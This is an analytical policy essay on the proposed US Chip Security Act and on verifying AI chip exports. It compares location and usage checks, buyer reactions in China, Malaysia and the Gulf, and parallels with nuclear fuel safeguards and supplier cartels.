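The Chip Security Act is the main American proposal for chip verification. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. It had not become law by mid-November, when it was one of three chip-security bills that Congress might add to the annual defence bill. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, expected the defence bill's final text in December.

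Under the committee's version, the commerce secretary would have up to a year to require a way of checking whether exported chips had gone to a forbidden destination. The secretary could choose among several methods, including site audits, company attestations and signals from the chip itself. Rehman, who has no legal background, points out that one method would be enough, so the law could lead to anything from continuous tracking to little more than paperwork.

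The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, said in an interview that representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, had privately told him they could meet the requirements. He said Nvidia had put nothing in writing (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026).

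Foster's account is plausible because Nvidia is already developing location software. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reports that the software will estimate a chip's location from the time the chip takes to communicate with Nvidia's servers. Nvidia plans to introduce it as an optional feature on its Blackwell chips. The US government could make installing it a condition of export licenses.

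Gulf companies have already accepted some conditions. When Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in 2024 in G42, an Emirati AI company that had been phasing out Chinese equipment, the two companies gave binding assurances to the American and Emirati governments. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved sales of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each to G42 and the Saudi company Humain. Both had to meet security and reporting requirements, though the department announced few details. A broader American programme requires approved foreign data centres to keep inventory logs and report twice a year.

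### How location and usage checks work

In a location check based on delay, a trusted server at a known place sends a message to a chip. The chip signs its reply with a secret key, so another computer cannot easily reply in its place. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 5 milliseconds, the reply must have come from within 500 km of the server. A chip in southern Malaysia could reply to a server in Singapore within a millisecond or two, while a reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, would take at least 26 milliseconds.

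A chip's owner can hide its location by adding delay, though this should not make a distant chip look close. Ordinary internet traffic takes slow, indirect routes, and if the checker allows for the extra time, a distant chip on a fast private line could appear to be in an approved country. An attacker could also take control of one of the servers. The method works only once a chip is running on a network, so it cannot detect smuggling during shipment. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year.

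Their paper compares this with several other methods that the government, exporters or independent auditors could use within about a year.

| Method | What the checker does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Export records | Traces a sample of chips from maker to data centre | Sellers can forge documents |
| Site inspection | Counts chips and reads serial numbers | Expensive, and owners can stage the site |
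| Remote video | Watches fixed cameras or directs staff through the building | Owners could fake the video with AI |
| Return request | Asks for particular chips within 24 to 48 hours | Needs trained staff and secure storage nearby |
| Customer check | Looks for hidden owners before a sale | Cannot follow the chip afterwards |
| Business check | Compares the customer's stated use with its known business | Easy for a plausible company to pass |
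| Cloud audit | Reviews how much computing power a provider gives each customer | Intrusive for the provider |

Return requests use random sampling. If an owner had smuggled away 10% of its chips, a random request for 20 would include at least one missing chip about 88% of the time. If only 1% were missing, the chance would fall to 18%, so a checker would have to repeat the request many times.

The inspector also has to be able to tell real chips from fakes. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men connected with the server maker Super Micro with smuggling chips to China. They allege that the scheme used non-working copies of servers, with realistic labels, to deceive inspectors. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the data centre's law firm.

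Usage checks are less developed. Avellar and Grunewald rate the effectiveness of the business check as low and that of the cloud audit as medium. Neither shows what a customer computed, though a cloud audit could reveal that a supposedly small firm was renting enough capacity to train a large model.

### How buyers have reacted

China's government objected before any location requirement existed. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible "backdoors" in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited calls in Congress for tracking features. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or remote off switches. Chinese authorities later discouraged companies from buying the H20. They may have used the security complaint partly to help Chinese chipmakers, but the episode still shows that a proposed American check can make American chips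 harder to sell in China.

Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance have shifted spending from Nvidia to domestic chips, according to Reuters' *Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips after US curbs* (2026). They were responding to US scrutiny of Nvidia's Chinese business and tighter limits on renting its chips remotely. Because they were reacting to lost access, the shift does not show that they would refuse chips with location checks.

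Malaysia's interest in Huawei is also weak evidence of a reaction to verification. Its AI project is meant to give the country more control over national data, and a person familiar with the government's discussions said the government saw the choice as purely commercial (Сизов, 2026, *Малайзія розглядає чіпи Huawei для проєкту штучного інтелекту, попри попередження США*). According to the same article, Malaysia's would be the first foreign government known to have officially chosen Chinese AI chips over American ones.

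American supply to the region has also become less certain. According to Tanner's *Nvidia's manufacturing partners halt server shipments to SEA*, Nvidia has reportedly told Dell, Super Micro and other manufacturers to stop shipping servers with its chips to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand. A buyer that cannot get American chips has reason to consider Huawei, regardless of its views on inspection.

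The Gulf companies accepted their conditions, but they also received scarce chips and closer ties with Washington. There is still no clear case of a buyer choosing a Chinese chip because the American one came with a location check. Until such checks become compulsory, buyers will have few chances to show how much they object to them.

### The leverage inequality for three buyers

As in the nuclear cases, a buyer should accept verification if A − c ≥ B. The judgements below about chip buyers are inferences from the supply figures and the buyers' behaviour.

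| Buyer | American offer (A) | Cost of verification (c) | Outside option (B) | American leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gulf state building large data centres | Very high | Low for location checks, higher for usage checks | Poor while Huawei is short of chips | Strong |
| Middle power with a modest government project | Moderate | Higher if the project is meant to reduce foreign control | Reasonable if China reserves chips for it | Limited |
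| China | High for companies, lower for a government that wants independence | Very high for the government | Domestic chips, rented computing and smuggling | Weak |

The approvals for G42 and Humain show why Gulf states lack a good alternative to American chips. Cottier and Bye count one of Nvidia's latest chips as about 2.5 H100s, so 70,000 of them would equal about 175,000 H100s. Huawei would have to supply a fifth of its 2026 output to match that. A Gulf government that wants its country to become a centre for AI computing also expects to serve American customers, who may not want to use Huawei chips.

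Gulf governments would find verification harder to accept if American auditors asked what those governments or their security services were computing. The Emirates accepted strict nuclear conditions because they did not want to enrich uranium anyway. They may be just as willing to prove that chips have not moved to China, but this would not show that they would accept every usage check.

Malaysia's government could run models on a few thousand older chips, so it gives up less by choosing Huawei. Washington can still offer better performance and Nvidia's more mature software. Huawei had only 5,270 monthly active developers in September, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). But if Malaysia's government mainly wants to control its own data, giving the US a right to check its chips would partly defeat the project's purpose. Washington probably has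 more leverage over Malaysia's private data centres, because their foreign customers want large numbers of Nvidia chips.

Chinese companies and the Chinese government have different interests. A developer short of chips might gladly accept a location check in return for Nvidia's best model, but the government may refuse because the check would let a rival collect information about China's AI industry. A location check would also do little to control chips sold legally to China, since they are supposed to be there. The United States would need usage checks to find out whether the Chinese military was using the chips, and China would probably object to those even more.

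### Where chips differ from reactor fuel

A light-water reactor needed new fuel about once a year, but an AI chip keeps working after deliveries stop. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, where about 0.45% were replaced each year. At that rate, a buyer would lose about 2% of its chips in five years, so threatening to withhold replacements would put very little pressure on the buyer.

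New generations of chips are a better parallel to the yearly reload of reactor fuel. The world's total AI computing capacity has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022 (Emberson, *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*). If that continued, the share held by a country that received no more chips would fall to about 30% of its starting level after one year and 3% after three. A company competing to build the most capable models could not tolerate this for long, but a government running a translation service might not mind, because its old chips would still be adequate.

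This also affects how much a supplier should sell at once. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029. An offer that large might win concessions before the sale, but once the chips arrived, the United States would have much less to withhold, even if China broke the agreement the following month. India had a similar but much shorter cushion in 1980, when its fuel stock could run Tarapur for more than two years.

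Software and repairs give the supplier some continuing influence. Nvidia could withhold updates from an owner that blocked location checks, which might deprive the owner of new features and security fixes. But the chips would keep running their existing software, and a capable owner could write some of its own. Chips designed to stop working unless the manufacturer renews a digital licence would be closer to a fuel contract. The options reported for the Chip Security Act check where chips are but do not switch them off.

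A compulsory licence would increase American leverage over chips already sold but might discourage future buyers. In 1958, American officials worried that countries would avoid enriched-uranium reactors if only one supplier could fuel them. A foreign government might likewise avoid a chip that Washington could disable, especially for hospitals or defence.

Chips also allow a form of evasion that reactor fuel did not. A Chinese company can rent Nvidia chips in another country and use them remotely, and every chip will pass its location check. The Malaysian company YTL denied a report that its data-centre business had helped Chinese customers get such access (Tanner, *YTL denies report that its data centre gave China access to Nvidia*). Location checks help most against smuggling, but the Straits Times report describes the number of smuggled advanced chips as modest. If renting is the larger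 problem, verification has to cover cloud companies and their customers.

Under the "pursuit" principle, American inspectors could also follow the plutonium produced from American fuel. An AI model trained on American chips is a file that its owner can copy and run on Huawei chips, so a supplier that loses track of it is unlikely to find every copy.

India and Israel chose less convenient natural-uranium reactors to avoid depending on American enrichment. China's chip strategy is similar. Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them, with 384 in one system compared with 72 in a comparable Nvidia rack. This uses more electricity, but China has plenty, and an independent supply can weaken American leverage even if it is inefficient. However, Chinese companies still prefer Nvidia for the largest training runs.

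AI chips are harder to replace than enriched uranium because their supply chain spans several countries. France built an enrichment plant within about a decade of asking Britain for help, but a country that wanted to replace Nvidia would also need equivalents to TSMC, ASML and the South Korean memory makers. The United States depends on these companies too, which limits what it can demand, because the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea could object to conditions that hurt them. But the companies mostly make different parts of the same product, so they have less reason to undercut each other than rival reactor sellers did.

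The Non-Proliferation Treaty obliged most of the new enrichment suppliers to require inspection, but Huawei has no comparable duty to check what its customers do. A buyer that switches from Nvidia to Huawei may therefore avoid verification altogether, which a European utility could rarely do by switching from American to Soviet fuel.

### Attaching conditions early

Supporters of the Chip Security Act want exported chips to be verifiable soon, and Avellar and Grunewald describe methods that could begin within about a year. The leverage argument for acting soon is that buyers will agree to more verification now than they will once Huawei has chips to export. Epoch forecasts that Huawei will still be far behind Nvidia in 2030, but Huawei does not need to catch up to satisfy a government with modest plans. American leverage over such governments could therefore decline long before Huawei catches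 up.

Two nuclear cases support acting early. In 1955, some US officials wanted to offer to share enrichment technology, but the US did not make the offer until 1971. By then Europe had its own technology, so the offer came too late to gain much. Canada settled inspection terms with India only when the reactor was almost finished and India could do without Canadian fuel.

At Tarapur, India kept to the terms it had accepted in 1963 but refused the ones Congress added in 1978. Chip customers could object in the same way if the United States used a software update to impose location checks on chips they had already bought. Washington would avoid this by writing the checks into new contracts. The Act would give the commerce secretary up to a year to set requirements, so even if Congress passed it in December, many more chips could be exported without them.

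### Keeping buyers away from rivals

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has argued that American export restrictions help Huawei gain customers. People who share this concern may prefer voluntary checks or fewer conditions. They can point to China's reaction to the H20 chip and to the reactors that India and Israel obtained without strict inspection.

The enrichment market of the 1970s suggests that withholding supply is riskier than attaching verification conditions to it. The United States helped its competitors most when it stopped taking orders in 1974. Euratom's members also bought Soviet and European enrichment, but they kept accepting inspectors. By analogy, the reported halt in server shipments to Southeast Asia could help Huawei more than a cheap location check would. This is an inference, since nobody has yet compared how buyers respond to the two policies.

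Canada's 1958 advice to start with mild inspection before uninspected suppliers appeared is a middle course. A delay-based location check fits that approach better than frequent visits or audits of what customers compute, but it would detect less. Canada's mild terms did not stop India from using plutonium from its Canadian-built reactor in a nuclear test.

### Building a supplier cartel

The United States could agree on common verification terms with Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan, which makes much of the chipmaking equipment and materials. Buyers then could not get easier terms by choosing a supplier in another allied country. The Nuclear Suppliers Group is the strongest precedent, because its members tightened their inspection requirements after the American uranium monopoly ended.

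But that group included the Soviet Union from the start. A chip cartel without China would be more like the five Western suppliers that met in London in 1959. France was not part of those talks and was helping Israel build Dimona without inspections. Huawei could similarly supply a buyer that objected to verification. Its chip shortage limits this threat for now, but the threat will grow if Chinese production expands as planned.

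A cartel could also slow that growth by limiting China's access to chipmaking machines and memory. American secrecy about gaseous diffusion similarly made the French enrichment plant slower and more expensive to build, but did not prevent it. China has a larger economy than France had and a strong political reason to continue. Delay may still be valuable if the allies use it to make verification normal.

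### Seeking an agreement that includes China

An agreement with China would address the problem a Western cartel cannot solve, because both main suppliers would then ask buyers for similar checks. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that methods developed for export controls could later help verify international agreements on AI. Governments would at least know which methods had worked and how people had tried to cheat.

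After 1963, the Soviet Union supported IAEA inspection, in large part because it worried about West Germany's nuclear programme. This shows that a rival can join an inspection system while still competing in other ways. China might agree to chip verification if it feared that terrorists, or governments it distrusted, would misuse powerful AI. It would have much less reason to help if the checks served mainly to keep chips out of China.

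The Non-Proliferation Treaty also let the United States and the Soviet Union keep their weapons and exempted them from the inspection it required of others. The American and Chinese governments would more readily accept an AI agreement that left data centres in their countries uninspected. But such an agreement would omit the sites with the most computing power, and other countries could object to it as India objected to nuclear safeguards. If the agreement covered those sites, the United States would have to accept the kind of inspection it now asks of its customers. In 1957, Eisenhower's National Security Council rejected a much smaller step, declining to offer American civilian nuclear plants for IAEA inspection.
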